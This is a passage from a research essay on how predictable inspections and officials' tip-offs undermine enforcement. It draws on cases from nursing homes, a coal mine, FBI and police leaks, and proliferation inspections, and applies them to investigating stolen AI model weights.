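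Local governments probably played some part. Many issue public warnings on high-pollution days that ask people to drive less and save energy, and Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. This affected only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, so it can't explain much of the gap by itself. But a county that keeps failing air-quality standards can lose federal highway money, which gives its clean-air officials a reason to help polluters pass. Mu, Rubin and Zou later tested more than 1,300 monitors for suspicious gaps in the data in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (2021), and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that seemed to shut down strategically.

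The main weakness of Zou's study is its satellite data. The satellite passes once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures the whole column of air above a site, not the air people breathe. That makes the estimates noisy, but it shouldn't produce a six-day cycle. Zou found no cycle near stations that ran every day, and the cycle disappeared where stations closed. At stations that ran every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, so doubling the number of inspections might remove much of the incentive to game them.

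### Guessing the date

American nursing homes get an unannounced inspection at least once every 15 months. Homes can roughly predict the date, because 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one, according to *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026). Using payroll records and patient assessments, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found that homes put in less effort in the months after an inspection, when another was unlikely, and more as the next one approached. Patients were more likely to die in the months of low effort.

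Gandhi and colleagues built a model of how homes would behave under other schedules. They estimate that the threat of inspection now saves 886 lives a year, and that making the timing fully unpredictable would save about 10% more without any extra inspections. Fixed, regular dates would save 12.9% fewer. These figures depend on the model, since no regulator has tried either schedule. The pattern of effort over the year is much firmer evidence, and it suggests that an agency that keeps its dates secret can still reveal a good deal about them by inspecting at regular intervals.

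Homes' behavior close to the inspection is harder to interpret. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that on the day of the strongest response, homes added about ten hours of nurses' work and nearly seven of nursing assistants'. The homes also admitted 9% fewer patients and temporarily discharged 4% more, mostly to hospitals, which left more staff for each remaining patient. Nearly all of this stopped as soon as the inspection ended. Huang and Hirth found a similar rise in Oklahoma, where staffing was 6.3% higher during inspections.

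An inspection lasts several days, so a home can call in extra staff after the inspectors arrive. Because the official data don't record start dates reliably, Chen and Dillender couldn't establish how much of the response came before the inspection. Temporary discharges and vaccinations peaked earlier than staffing, which suggests some preparation. Chen and Dillender also cite press reports that inspection dates sometimes leak. Gandhi and colleagues think homes are mostly responding to the general risk of an inspection, not to tip-offs about exact dates. Some homes may well get tip-offs, but how often can't be determined from either study.

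The inspection ratings still distinguished good homes from bad ones. Chen and Dillender estimate that staying in a home with an above-median rating lowered a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points. Preparation raises every home's score, but the ranking can stay accurate if most homes prepare about equally well. A leak that reached only homes with a friend in the inspectorate would be worse because it would also distort the ranking.

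### A null result from Danish hospitals

The study with the strongest design in this literature, a randomised trial, found no clear effect. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) recruited 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. Each received the date of a meeting with the inspectors and had reason to expect an inspection in the two days before it. The inspectors came to eleven hospitals on those days and to the other twelve about three months early. Both groups met about 96% of the standards. The hospitals inspected early did worse by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points worse to 1.3 points better.

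This result doesn't prove that surprise is useless, for two reasons. The hospitals took part on the condition that the results would stay unpublished and wouldn't affect their accreditation, so those told the date in advance had little reason to prepare. Violations were also rare. The hospitals that expected the inspectors failed about 3.5% of the checks, so a 30% increase, as large as the effect on critical violations in Las Vegas, would be only about one percentage point, well inside the margin of error. The trial does make a large effect unlikely where nothing is at stake.

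Other hospital studies suggest the opposite but have weaker designs. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* followed a single hospital, whose performance rose steeply before a scheduled inspection and fell immediately afterwards. Ehlers and colleagues mention a pilot study in two Australian accreditation programmes, which indicated that more organisations would fail if inspectors came at short notice. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, Australia then ran a larger trial in 2017 and made short-notice inspections compulsory for all hospitals. Short notice there can mean 48 hours, which still gives hospitals plenty of time to prepare.

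Staff may also change their behaviour because someone is watching. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to American hospitals during surprise inspections with patients admitted in the weeks before and after. The death rate was lower among those admitted during inspections. In major teaching hospitals, it was 5.93%, compared with 6.41% in the surrounding weeks. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, the improvement didn't seem to come from the things that inspectors check, such as infections, and the researchers suggested that staff were generally more alert. Because these visits were unannounced, the result is evidence about the effect of being watched, not of being warned. Some of the changes in nursing homes during inspections may have the same cause.

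### The Upper Big Branch mine

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal law requires the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to inspect mines without warning. MSHA's report on the disaster, quoted in Security Magazine, concluded that Massey routinely had staff warn the miners when inspectors arrived. The workers could then hide violations, and the company could avoid fixing the major problems that led to the explosion.

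Prosecutors said that Hughie Stover, the head of security, made the guards act as lookouts and announce over the radio that an inspector had arrived. The guards had their own channel, which staff in the mine office could hear, according to Price in *UBB blast investigations result in arrest*. Fox News (2014) reported that the father of one victim told a congressional panel the message was that "a man" was on the property. Staff used the time it took an inspector to get from the gate to the underground workings. Gary May, the mine's superintendent, admitted to a conspiracy that included giving advance notice, falsifying safety records and altering the ventilation before inspectors could get below, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

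Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, anyone who gives advance notice of an inspection faces at most six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. The Occupational Safety and Health Act sets the same maximum for other workplaces. Joseph Main, then the head of MSHA, said in 2012 that the penalties appeared too weak to deter people. That March, inspectors answering a complaint at another West Virginia mine found that a truck driver had reportedly announced them over citizens' band radio, according to ISHN's *Illegal and advance notice of mine inspections still going on and on*. The inspectors found 14 violations, including build-ups of combustible material.

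Stover was convicted of the cover-up, which carried much higher penalties. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had told federal agents that the warnings never happened and that he would have fired any guard who gave one. But the guards had routinely written the warnings down. Stover later had a guard throw the logs into a dumpster at the mine, and the FBI found them there after grand jury testimony revealed their location, according to West Virginia Record's *Conviction of former Montcoal security chief affirmed by Fourth Circuit*. Prosecutors asked for 25 years. The judge followed the sentencing guidelines and gave him three, Public Radio Tulsa's *Ex-Mine Security Chief Sentenced To Three Years* (2012) reported. An appeals court upheld the conviction.

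May was sentenced to 21 months in prison. David Hughart, who ran another Massey subsidiary, received 42 months after admitting to a similar conspiracy that involved advance notice. In 2015 a jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate safety standards, and he served a year in prison.

The guards in this case worked for the target and reported what they saw at the gate. No official leaked anything, so this wasn't insider leakage in the strict sense, but it does show that an inspectorate can keep its dates secret and still fail to surprise the target when its inspectors arrive. A search team that has to sign in at a data centre's front desk would have the same problem. The case also left an unusual amount of evidence because the guards treated the warnings as part of their job and logged them, whereas someone who sells a date to a thief is unlikely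 to keep a log.

### How much carries over to stolen weights

The people in these studies learned of inspections from a calendar, an appointment, a regular interval or the sight of an inspector. Their behaviour is therefore evidence of how much damage a warning does once someone has it, but not of how often corrupt officials or employees give one.

Inspections known in advance still find violations fairly often. With an appointment, kitchens in Maricopa County still broke the five rules about 47% as often as before. If investigators would arrest half of the suspects who get no warning, and a warning cut this by the same proportion, they would still arrest about 24% of the suspects who are warned. This estimate is probably too optimistic for weight theft, because a thief risks prison while a kitchen risks a bad grade, so the thief has much more reason to use the time well.

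The larger difference is that a thief who is warned of a search can move the weights elsewhere and never bring them back, so a second search of the same flat may find nothing. A restaurant that cleans up for an inspector has to keep cleaning, or inspectors will catch it on the next surprise visit. Massey could change the airflow in its mine for an afternoon, but inspectors could still return to the mine later. Inspectors who lose one visit to a leak can therefore try again, and if one visit in ten leaks, they still find most of the problems on the other nine.

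A thief can delete the copy on a laptop quickly, just as the staff in Las Vegas can wash their hands within minutes. The developer's server logs, a cloud company's account records and a bank's payment records are more like the plumbing, because an ordinary suspect can't reach them. If investigators secure those records first, they may lose the file to a later leak but still be able to prosecute. This protection is weaker when the suspect works on the developer's own security team and can edit the logs.

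The studies apply most directly to routine inspections of companies that hold weights lawfully, and partly to checks on exported AI chips and to weapons inspections. With a day's notice, a developer could revoke extra staff members' access to the weights and restore it the following week, much as nursing homes call in nurses for a few days. But it couldn't rebuild its network in that time. An announced visit might therefore be enough to check how a company has built its systems, while checking who can open the weights requires a surprise visit or access records that the company can't rewrite.

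## Cases in which officials warned the targets of investigations

Officials sometimes warn suspects that they are under investigation, and investigators occasionally find out. Five such cases are publicly documented in detail. The warnings came from an FBI supervisor, a US Navy investigator, a Mexican police commander, a Canadian intelligence director and a British police analyst. None of the cases concerned AI, but the FBI case is probably the closest to what might follow a theft of model weights, because the investigation centred on a Chinese company and the FBI was waiting for suspects to enter the United States.

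### The FBI supervisor and CEFC

Charles McGonigal ran counterintelligence at the FBI's New York office from October 2016 until he retired in September 2018. He supervised a criminal investigation of CEFC China Energy, a Shanghai conglomerate, and a linked nonprofit, the China Energy Fund Committee. The FBI suspected the nonprofit's head, Patrick Ho, of bribing African officials to win oil rights for CEFC. In September 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general published a report on McGonigal's leaks. *Justice Dept. OIG Releases Report on Ex-FBI Agent's Alleged Misconduct* (McBrien, 2025) quotes the report's finding that he "obstructed a criminal investigation that he was then supervising".

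In June 2017 McGonigal met an Albanian official, called Person B by the inspector general, who also worked for CEFC. Person B later told the FBI that McGonigal had said something like "we are looking into them" or "we are going after them", according to a New York Post story quoted in Townhall's *Disgraced FBI Official Let Chinese Energy Firm Know* (2025). The day after the meeting, Person B travelled to Washington and told Ho that the FBI seemed to be planning to arrest him and perhaps others. Person B also told CEFC's chairman, Ye Jianming, who warned Gal Luft, an energy consultant and US citizen living in Maryland.

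At that point the FBI wasn't ready to arrest anyone. In July and August officials drew up criminal complaints against five people so that agents could arrest them when they next came to the United States. Investigators noticed unusual movements by the targets around this time, according to NTD's *Sentenced Ex-FBI Official Tipped Off Chinese Company, Compromised Investigation and Arrest* (2025). Luft never came back. The FBI had planned to search his home and phone when he arrived, but it didn't seek the warrant, and the inspector general called this a missed opportunity to gather evidence. Agents could presumably have searched the house without him, but that might have confirmed the rumour to the other suspects, and Luft probably had his phone with him. A thief who stays abroad can also keep a drive of stolen weights out of investigators' reach.

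Ho received the same warning, and Luft also urged him to stay away. Person B had hidden the source of the information, so the people who heard it tried to check it. In November 2017 James Biden, a CEFC consultant and brother of former president Joe Biden, asked a retired Secret Service agent whether there was a warrant for Ho. The agent found none but cautioned that such searches can miss sensitive warrants. The FBI concluded that James Biden or someone else then probably told Ho it was safe to travel, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Biden’s Brother James Hired Ex-Secret Service Agent To Help Chinese Business Client*. James Biden told Congress that he had not planned to inform Ho, and the inspector general did not say that Biden broke the law. Ho flew to New York that month, and FBI agents arrested him. A jury convicted him in 2018, and he received three years in prison.

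The leak did not ruin the whole case. News of the investigation had got out, but the warrant had stayed secret, and a search that found nothing apparently outweighed two correct warnings. Person B, who was invited to the same CEFC event in New York, was more careful and called McGonigal to ask about it. McGonigal advised Person B to stay in Albania.

The evidence that the leak caused Luft's absence comes partly from Luft himself. He told American investigators in Belgium that he had stayed away because of the warning. Prosecutors later charged him with lying to the FBI in a 2019 interview and with acting as an unregistered agent for China. He says the charges are political. His explanation for staying away is fairly believable, because Person B separately described the same chain of warnings. Police in Cyprus arrested Luft in 2023, more than five years after the FBI had hoped to arrest him,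 and he fled while on bail.

#### Motive

No public evidence shows that anyone paid McGonigal for the warning. He told investigators that he had acted out of "bravado". But after first meeting Person B, he wrote to a business associate that he now had a contact in the Albanian government "for future business development", NTD reports. He kept meeting Person B against the case agents' advice, and he kept asking those agents for updates without mentioning the meetings. He hoped to do a business deal with Person B after retiring, according to *Watchdog reveals new misconduct by jailed former FBI official and Chinese firm*, NBC News Clone's adapted copy of an NBC News story.

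McGonigal also took at least $225,000 from a different Albanian contact and hid the money and their travels together from the FBI, according to a court filing published by the Office of Government Ethics (2023). That money was apparently unrelated to CEFC. In economic models of bribery, officials are paid for what they do, but McGonigal may not have been paid for the warning. He seems to have wanted to impress someone who could be useful later, and an audit of his bank account would not have revealed that motive.

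#### Detection

The first known suspicion of McGonigal arose in 2018, when British authorities who were watching a Russian in London saw him meet McGonigal and told the FBI. The FBI used the meeting as part of its grounds for an investigation, according to a Business Insider story excerpted by FBI Studies (2023), a website about the bureau. A police sergeant in New York also reported to the FBI that a college student had said an FBI agent gave her access to confidential files. McGonigal had helped to arrange a police internship for the student, whose father interested him, according to the indictment as described by Fortune (2023).

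Neither clue pointed to CEFC. In 2019 Luft told the FBI that someone in the government had tipped off the company, but it isn't clear from public accounts how far agents pursued this at the time. Person B described the leak to the FBI in 2022, five years after it happened. McGonigal gave his own account in November 2023, and the public learned of it almost two years later. The inspector general concluded that the full extent of his leaks remains unknown.

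McGonigal is serving six and a half years in prison for other crimes. He received 50 months for secretly working for Oleg Deripaska, a Russian oligarch under US sanctions, after leaving the FBI, and 28 months for concealing the Albanian payments. The second case covered only the concealment and not what he had done for his Albanian contacts, as the national-security blog emptywheel points out. Nobody has charged him with leaking the CEFC investigation. The usual time limit for federal charges is five years, and it had probably expired by the time he described the leak himself. To convict him of giving notice of a search, prosecutors would also have had to prove that he meant to prevent a seizure, which would have been difficult if he was only showing off.

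Prosecutors told the court that the FBI also had to review numerous investigations unrelated to CEFC to make sure that McGonigal had not compromised them. If the head of an AI company's security team turned out to be leaking, the company would similarly have to review every inquiry that person had overseen.

### A navy investigator who searched the files

John Beliveau was a supervisory agent at the US Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS). His friend Leonard Francis, a contractor known as "Fat Leonard", supplied American warships in Asian ports. Francis overcharged the Navy by tens of millions of dollars and bribed officers to send ships to ports he served. NCIS was investigating him. Beliveau was not on the team, but he could search the agency's database, and for about two years he looked up reports on Francis's company and passed them to Francis.

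From the reports, Francis learned which witnesses were cooperating, what records the investigators had obtained and what they planned to do next. Beliveau also advised him on how to respond. In return, Francis bribed him with cash, travel and prostitutes. They communicated directly, often by text message, and in one message Beliveau complained that Francis paid prostitutes more than he paid Beliveau. Francis kept supplying ships during the investigation, so the harm from the leak included some of the fraud that a faster investigation might have stopped.

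Once investigators suspected Beliveau, they used the leak to mislead Francis by putting a false report in the database that the case was closing. Francis flew to San Diego in September 2013 to meet Navy officials, and agents arrested him in his hotel. Other agents arrested Beliveau in Virginia. He pleaded guilty to bribery and conspiracy, and in 2016 a judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison and ordered him to repay $20 million.

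An exposure calculation based on the case team would have left out Beliveau and everyone else outside the team who could open the files. In a leak inquiry at an AI company, exposure likewise depends on how many people can read the ticket, the shared folder or the chat channel, which may be far more than the number who work on the case.

### A police commander trusted by the DEA

Iván Reyes Arzate commanded a Mexican federal police unit that US agencies had screened and trained so that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could share intelligence with it. He therefore knew more about American investigations than most Mexican officials did. In 2016, DEA agents monitoring suspected traffickers' communications found that the suspects knew about the investigation and had a photograph of someone they believed was an informant. Prosecutors traced the leak to Reyes Arzate.

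He surrendered in Chicago in February 2017, admitted conspiring to obstruct the investigation and received 40 months in prison. Prosecutors in New York then charged him with helping traffickers in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars in bribes. He pleaded guilty to a cocaine conspiracy in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to ten years. His best-documented motive was money, and he dealt with the traffickers over a long period.

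A warning that names an informant can be fatal. In 2011, according to a ProPublica investigation, the DEA gave the same Mexican unit information that could be used to track two leaders of the Zetas cartel. Someone leaked it, and the cartel killed dozens and perhaps hundreds of people in and around the town of Allende while trying to punish whoever had informed on them. Reyes Arzate's convictions do not cover that leak, and the public record doesn't establish who was responsible. An AI company employee who reports a colleague for copying weights would normally face far less risk, but a leak could still expose them to retaliation, especially if the thief works for a foreign state.

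### An intelligence director who wrote to strangers

Cameron Ortis, a civilian, led the national intelligence centre of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Canada's federal police force. He had earlier run a small unit that prepared highly classified briefings, which gave him access to material from Canada's allies. In 2015 he sent anonymous emails to Vincent Ramos, whose company, Phantom Secure, sold encrypted phones to organised criminals. Ortis attached excerpts from police intelligence about Ramos and offered the full documents for 20,000 Canadian dollars. He also disclosed secret information to two men whom the police suspected of laundering money, and tried to reach a third.

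American agents arrested Ramos in March 2018. Investigators found the emails on his laptop, and the attached documents eventually led them to Ortis. Police arrested Ortis in September 2019, about four years after he wrote to Ramos.

Ortis said at his trial that he had been running a secret operation, based on a tip from a foreign agency, to draw the suspects to an email service that spies could monitor. The company behind the service denied any such role. A jury convicted him of all six charges in November 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 14 years, less time already served. No public evidence shows that Ortis received any money, and the judge said his reasons remained a mystery. The harm is also hard to measure. Ramos stayed free for about three years after the emails, but nobody has shown that he would have been arrested sooner without them.

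### An analyst who told a friend

In April 2020, Natalie Mottram, who worked for Cheshire Police in England and was on loan to a regional organised-crime unit, told a friend, Jonathan Kay, that police could read messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. French and Dutch investigators had broken into the network, and British police were reading its messages. The news reached an EncroChat user, who passed it on over the network, writing that the source was a woman who worked for the police, that officers were reading messages about 48 hours late, and that they were acting only on firearms for the time being.

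The police saw the warning because they were reading messages on the network. To test Mottram, they gave her a false intelligence report about Kay and watched her tell him about it. They arrested her in June 2020. She admitted misconduct in public office, among other offences, and in November 2023 a judge sentenced her to three years and nine months in prison. Kay also went to prison.

The EncroChat operation survived this leak. The network's operators found the intrusion themselves in June and told users to throw away their phones. By early July, British police had arrested more than 700 people. The April warning could have destroyed the operation if most users had seen and believed it. Some who saw it may have deleted messages or changed phones, and nobody can count the cases lost that way.

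### Money, friendship and the problem of finding a buyer

| Official | Apparent motive | How the warning travelled | First known warning | First known evidence of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGonigal | Business prospects; "bravado" by his own account | Spoken remarks, through a go-between | June 2017 | 2019 |
| Beliveau | Cash, travel and prostitutes | Directly to a friend, with copied reports | About 2011 | By 2013 |
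| Reyes Arzate | Bribes | Through contacts among traffickers | 2016 or earlier | 2016 |
| Ortis | Unknown; asked for money | Anonymous emails to strangers | 2015 | 2018 |
| Mottram | Friendship | Spoken to a friend, who told others | April 2020 | April 2020 |

These cases broadly fit the prediction that warnings are hard to sell to strangers. Ortis is the only one of the five known to have approached strangers, and there is no sign that he was paid. The others already had a friend, a business contact or a paying criminal to tell. In an inquiry into stolen weights, the people most likely to warn the suspect may therefore be friends and former teammates, who could include the engineer the AI company asks to pull the suspect's server logs.

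Higher pay would probably have done little to stop Mottram, who seems to have acted out of friendship. It might have stopped McGonigal, who was looking to a business career after the FBI, but only if it had outweighed what he hoped to gain from future deals. Beliveau and Reyes Arzate most resemble the officers in the bribery models. Even Beliveau's case involved friendship as well as money, and the friendship gave him a buyer he could trust.

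No court found that ideology or threats had driven any of the five, but older spy cases show that ideology can lead an official to warn a target. In 1951 Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and committed communist stationed in Washington, learned that investigators had identified the diplomat Donald Maclean as a Soviet spy. Philby sent word through another member of their circle, Guy Burgess, and Maclean fled England on the Friday before officials planned to question him. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow mainly for money, told Soviet intelligence in 1989 that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, an American diplomat. Bloch then received a coded telephone warning, and prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

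In both cases, a foreign intelligence service already had agents on both sides of the investigation, so the official didn't need to find a buyer. This is probably the most worrying route for model weights. If a state has recruited both an engineer and someone in the FBI, the engineer can receive a warning without knowing who sent it. The state could also use coercion through the same channel, for instance by threatening relatives who live in its territory. The five recent cases don't show how common either would be.

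#### Go-betweens and repeated warnings

A go-between hides the official's identity from the suspect, which protects the official if the suspect is later arrested and questioned, but it also makes the warning harder to believe. Ho could not have known that the rumour came from the supervisor of his own investigation, and a retired agent's failed search was apparently enough to reassure him. Direct contact is more convincing but leaves both sides with evidence against each other, such as the text messages that helped to convict Beliveau.

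Using a go-between also adds a witness. Person B learned of McGonigal's remark and eventually told the FBI. Mottram told one friend, and within weeks a description of her was circulating on a criminal phone network. Anyone who hears a spoken remark can write it down, though speaking may feel safer than sending an email.

Some leaks consist of a single warning, as the exposure calculation assumes, but others run for years. Beliveau's leak was worse than a single warning in that each new report let Francis adapt to what investigators had just learned. But it also made Francis dependent on Beliveau. A suspect who has heard one rumour may stay away indefinitely, while one who receives regular reports may come back when told that the danger has passed. Investigators could exploit that dependence only because they had found the leak and kept quiet about it.

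Police used false information to salvage an arrest in the Francis case and to identify the leaker in the Mottram case. Either use could work in a weights case, though less well. A false report that an inquiry has closed might persuade a thief to come home, but it wouldn't recover copies the thief had already handed over.

### Leaks that nobody detects

In most of these cases, the evidence came from the suspects' side. Investigators read the traffickers' communications, Ramos's laptop and the EncroChat messages, and Person B and Luft both talked to the FBI. As far as the public record shows, routine monitoring of the officials played a smaller part. A leak is therefore much more likely to surface if the suspect is later arrested, keeps written records or uses a phone that the police can read. Successful leaks prevent some of these things, so the known cases leave out many of the most successful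 leaks.

The known cases probably also exaggerate the role of money and long-running relationships, which create bank records, messages and repeated chances of discovery. Hypothetically, if investigators discover half of all long-running paid leaks but only 5% of single remarks to a friend, then finding four paid leaks and one remark would imply about eight paid leaks and twenty remarks in total. Paid leaks would make up 80% of the known cases but less than 30% of all cases.

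Complaint figures can't establish how common such leaks are. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) records 968 complaints involving the FBI from April to September 2025. The office opened nine investigations and referred 69 allegations to the FBI's own inspectors. It considered most of the complaints to be management issues and passed them to the FBI. The figures don't show how many complaints concerned leaks, and a leak that nobody noticed would not have produced one. The inspector general described McGonigal's conduct as "extraordinary". That may well be right for someone of his rank, but the office mostly learns of leaks years later through other cases, so it can't be sure how rare they are.

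The harm is also uncertain because suspects miss flights, change phones and move money for many reasons, and investigations stall without any leak. The CEFC case has unusually good evidence of harm because the FBI had already prepared the complaints, knew when to expect Luft and could later ask him why he hadn't come. In Ortis's case, investigators have the warning but no clear way to tell what Ramos would have done without it. The leak probably caused some of the delay before Ramos's arrest, since he is unlikely to have ignored secret police files about himself, but attributing the whole delay to it would exaggerate the harm.

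### Warnings obtained by hacking

In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several US telephone companies. The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered law-enforcement requests. Such information can reveal which telephone numbers the authorities are watching, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn whether the FBI had discovered its agents. Nobody has publicly shown that a particular suspect escaped because of the breach.

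An earlier case in Mexico had clearer consequences. While the FBI was working on the case against Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the former head of the Sinaloa cartel, a hacker watched who entered and left the US Embassy in Mexico City and identified an FBI official who worked with the Mexican police. The hacker could see the official's calls and the phone's location, according to a CNN story carried by the television station KTVZ. An FBI case agent said the cartel used the information to intimidate potential sources and witnesses and, in some instances, to kill them. The cartel did not need a corrupt FBI official, because an official who carried a phone to a meeting could expose a source.

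The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2025 that the FBI's defences against this kind of tracking still had gaps. The FBI's assessment of the threat left out dangers that an earlier internal assessment had identified, and the early outline of its strategy did not assign responsibility to officials with the authority to carry it out. The advanced training was voluntary, and the bureau lacked the resources to give it to everyone who needed it. The inspector general reported that the FBI accepted all four of its recommendations.

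Hacking differs from insider leakage mainly in scale. McGonigal could reveal the cases he supervised or asked about, while a hacker inside a wiretap system might see every investigation that uses it. An agency that mistakes a hack for a leak may also spend months looking for a traitor while the hackers keep reading its files.

The exposure calculation can include hacking as a separate risk. Suppose that each month hackers have a 5% chance of reading the case file, and each person who knows the secret still has a 0.5% chance of leaking it. The 40-person, six-month investigation then has about a 22% chance of staying secret, down from 30%. For 12 people over two months, the chance falls from 89% to 80%. Removing people from the team reduces the hacking risk only if it also leaves fewer accounts and devices to attack, but finishing sooner reduces both risks.

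## Leaks and advance notice in counter-proliferation operations

Officials who work against the spread of weapons sometimes have a reason to warn a target, because an arrest may offend a government that their own country needs. Police officers rarely have this reason. A diplomat who gives such a warning may regard it as part of the job. Treaties and export rules also oblige inspectors to announce many of their visits, so a target can learn the date without a leak. Both problems could arise in a hunt for stolen model weights, especially if the thief or the buyer is abroad.

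### The steel buyer and the brigadier

In the 1980s Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian, tried to buy 25 tons of maraging steel from the American company Carpenter Technology. This very strong alloy is well suited to the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium. He also wanted beryllium, which bomb makers use to help start the chain reaction. He was working with Inam ul-Haq, a retired Pakistani brigadier whose firm bought equipment for A. Q. Khan, the head of Pakistan's enrichment programme.

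The United States was then arming Afghan rebels against the Soviet Union and needed Pakistan's help to do it. Under the Solarz Amendment of 1985, a country without nuclear weapons would lose American aid if it illegally bought American goods for a bomb, unless the president granted a waiver. Arresting Pervez could therefore endanger the war effort in Afghanistan.

Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst, helped set up an undercover operation with the Customs Service under a secret working group of intelligence, law-enforcement and State Department officials. *On the Nuclear Edge* (Hersh, 1993) reports that the group hid the plan from the State Department's Near East bureau, which handled relations with Pakistan. Members feared that the bureau would reveal the operation by sending Pakistan a formal protest, as they believed it had done before. The group's chairman, Fred McGoldrick, was himself a State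 Department official, and he agreed to keep the plan from his colleagues.

Agents arrested Pervez in July 1987. They also had a warrant for Inam but never caught him. Barlow says people in the State Department had told the Pakistani government about the warrant. In an interview carried in The Tribune's *Enemy within* (2025), he said Inam was supposed to come to the steel company in Pennsylvania but didn't show up. Barlow said he had "learned" of the tip-off but didn't say from whom. Dawn reported his broader claim that State Department staff tipped off the targets of sealed arrest warrants in undercover operations and illegally approved exports of restricted goods.

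The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives a slightly different version, in which Inam slipped out of the United States at the last minute. A last-minute departure would be stronger evidence of a warning than a missed appointment, because buyers miss appointments for many reasons.

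The most suggestive document records a meeting in Islamabad a few weeks after the arrest. Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that the department had tried and failed to get information about the customs investigation. But he said it had alerted Pakistan to an issue that needed urgent attention, through letters, the American ambassador and talks with the foreign minister. Zia answered that he understood "the idea of warning".

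So the State Department did send Pakistan urgent warnings of some kind. Armacost didn't say that anyone had mentioned an arrest, a warrant or Inam. His remark counts slightly against Barlow's version, because a department that couldn't find out about the investigation had little to leak. However, McGoldrick and perhaps a few others there did know about it. Even a vague warning may have been enough, since Inam had a large illegal order pending in Pennsylvania and wouldn't have needed to know the date of the arrest to decide to stay at home.

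Barlow took his suspicion to Defense Department investigators in 1990, and they referred it to the State Department's inspector general. In June 1992 that office reported that it had found no direct evidence that a specific action by either of two officials had warned the target. This wording comes from *Barlow v. United States*, a 2002 report to the Senate by Bruggink, a federal hearing officer, which blacks out the names. The finding concerns only two people, and a spoken warning from five years earlier would probably have left no direct evidence.

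Bruggink had to decide whether the Pentagon had wronged Barlow when it moved to dismiss him in 1989. He concluded that it hadn't, and that Barlow was by then fixed on the idea that the administration was covering up for Pakistan. But Bruggink also accepted that a senior intelligence officer had given a House subcommittee materially incorrect testimony in July 1987, which Barlow had rightly objected to on the spot. Barlow's fixation on a cover-up makes his unsupported word weaker evidence, though he could still be right about the warrant.

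The State Department's conduct also has a more innocent explanation. Richard Kerr, a senior CIA official at the time, told Hersh that the Near East bureau protested to Pakistan to persuade it to stop the smuggling without breaking off the relationship. Barlow and his customs colleagues thought the protests, which Pakistan routinely ignored, were really a way to signal what American investigators knew. Either way, a protest during an undercover operation would make the smugglers more cautious. On the public evidence, the department probably alerted Pakistan in general terms, but the charge that someone disclosed the warrant remains unproven.

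#### What Inam's escape cost

Prosecutors lost the man who knew most about the buying network, but they could still convict Pervez. They had taped his conversations with undercover agents, and the Canadian authorities had seized documents for them. Pervez's notebooks included the words "my expert is procurement manager for nuclear plant". In December 1987 a jury found Pervez guilty on five of eight counts and Inam guilty of conspiracy and false statements. According to the National Security Archive, a confidential source had told American diplomats that Pakistan was holding Inam and moving him around the part of Kashmir it controlled.

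The conviction changed little. That same month the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the network couldn't exist without the Pakistani government's approval, protection and funding. President Reagan invoked the Solarz Amendment in January 1988 and immediately waived it. Pervez later won a new trial, pleaded no contest to the beryllium charge and left prison in April 1990. American intelligence already believed in 1987 that Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for about six bombs, so catching Inam wouldn't have stopped the programme, though he might have led investigators to other suppliers.

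The suspicion continued after the case ended. In 1993, a senior customs official told Hersh that his service still had investigations involving Pakistan and still didn't tell the State Department about them. This secrecy protects the investigations, but diplomats may unknowingly interfere with one.

### Iraq's watch on the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UN inspectors had the right to visit any site without notice. But they travelled in convoys with Iraqi escorts through a police state, so they had trouble arriving by surprise.

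The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, reported that in 1991 Saddam Hussein's son Qusay and son-in-law Husayn Kamil used the state arms industry, the missile command and the units that guarded the president to conceal banned weapons. The Special Republican Guard hid enrichment equipment, missiles and technical documents, and political officers attached to its units often knew where the material was. Those officers belonged to the presidential security service, which was also well placed to hear about the inspectors' movements.

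Iraq could gain as much from delaying inspectors at the gate as from a tip-off. In June 1991, soldiers kept nuclear inspectors out of a military base near Baghdad. A few days later, the inspectors traced equipment from the base to another site, where soldiers again refused to let them in. The inspectors photographed trucks driving off with large magnets for uranium enrichment while soldiers fired into the air.

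Iraq also learned from the inspections themselves. Charles Duelfer, who led the group as special advisor to the director of central intelligence (DCI), wrote in the report's introduction that years of visits had taught Iraqi officials how outsiders examined their country (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004). They realised that American analysts thought in terms of buildings, so they moved key equipment out of buildings and dispersed it. Frequent inspections reveal something about an agency's methods even if the agency keeps every date secret.

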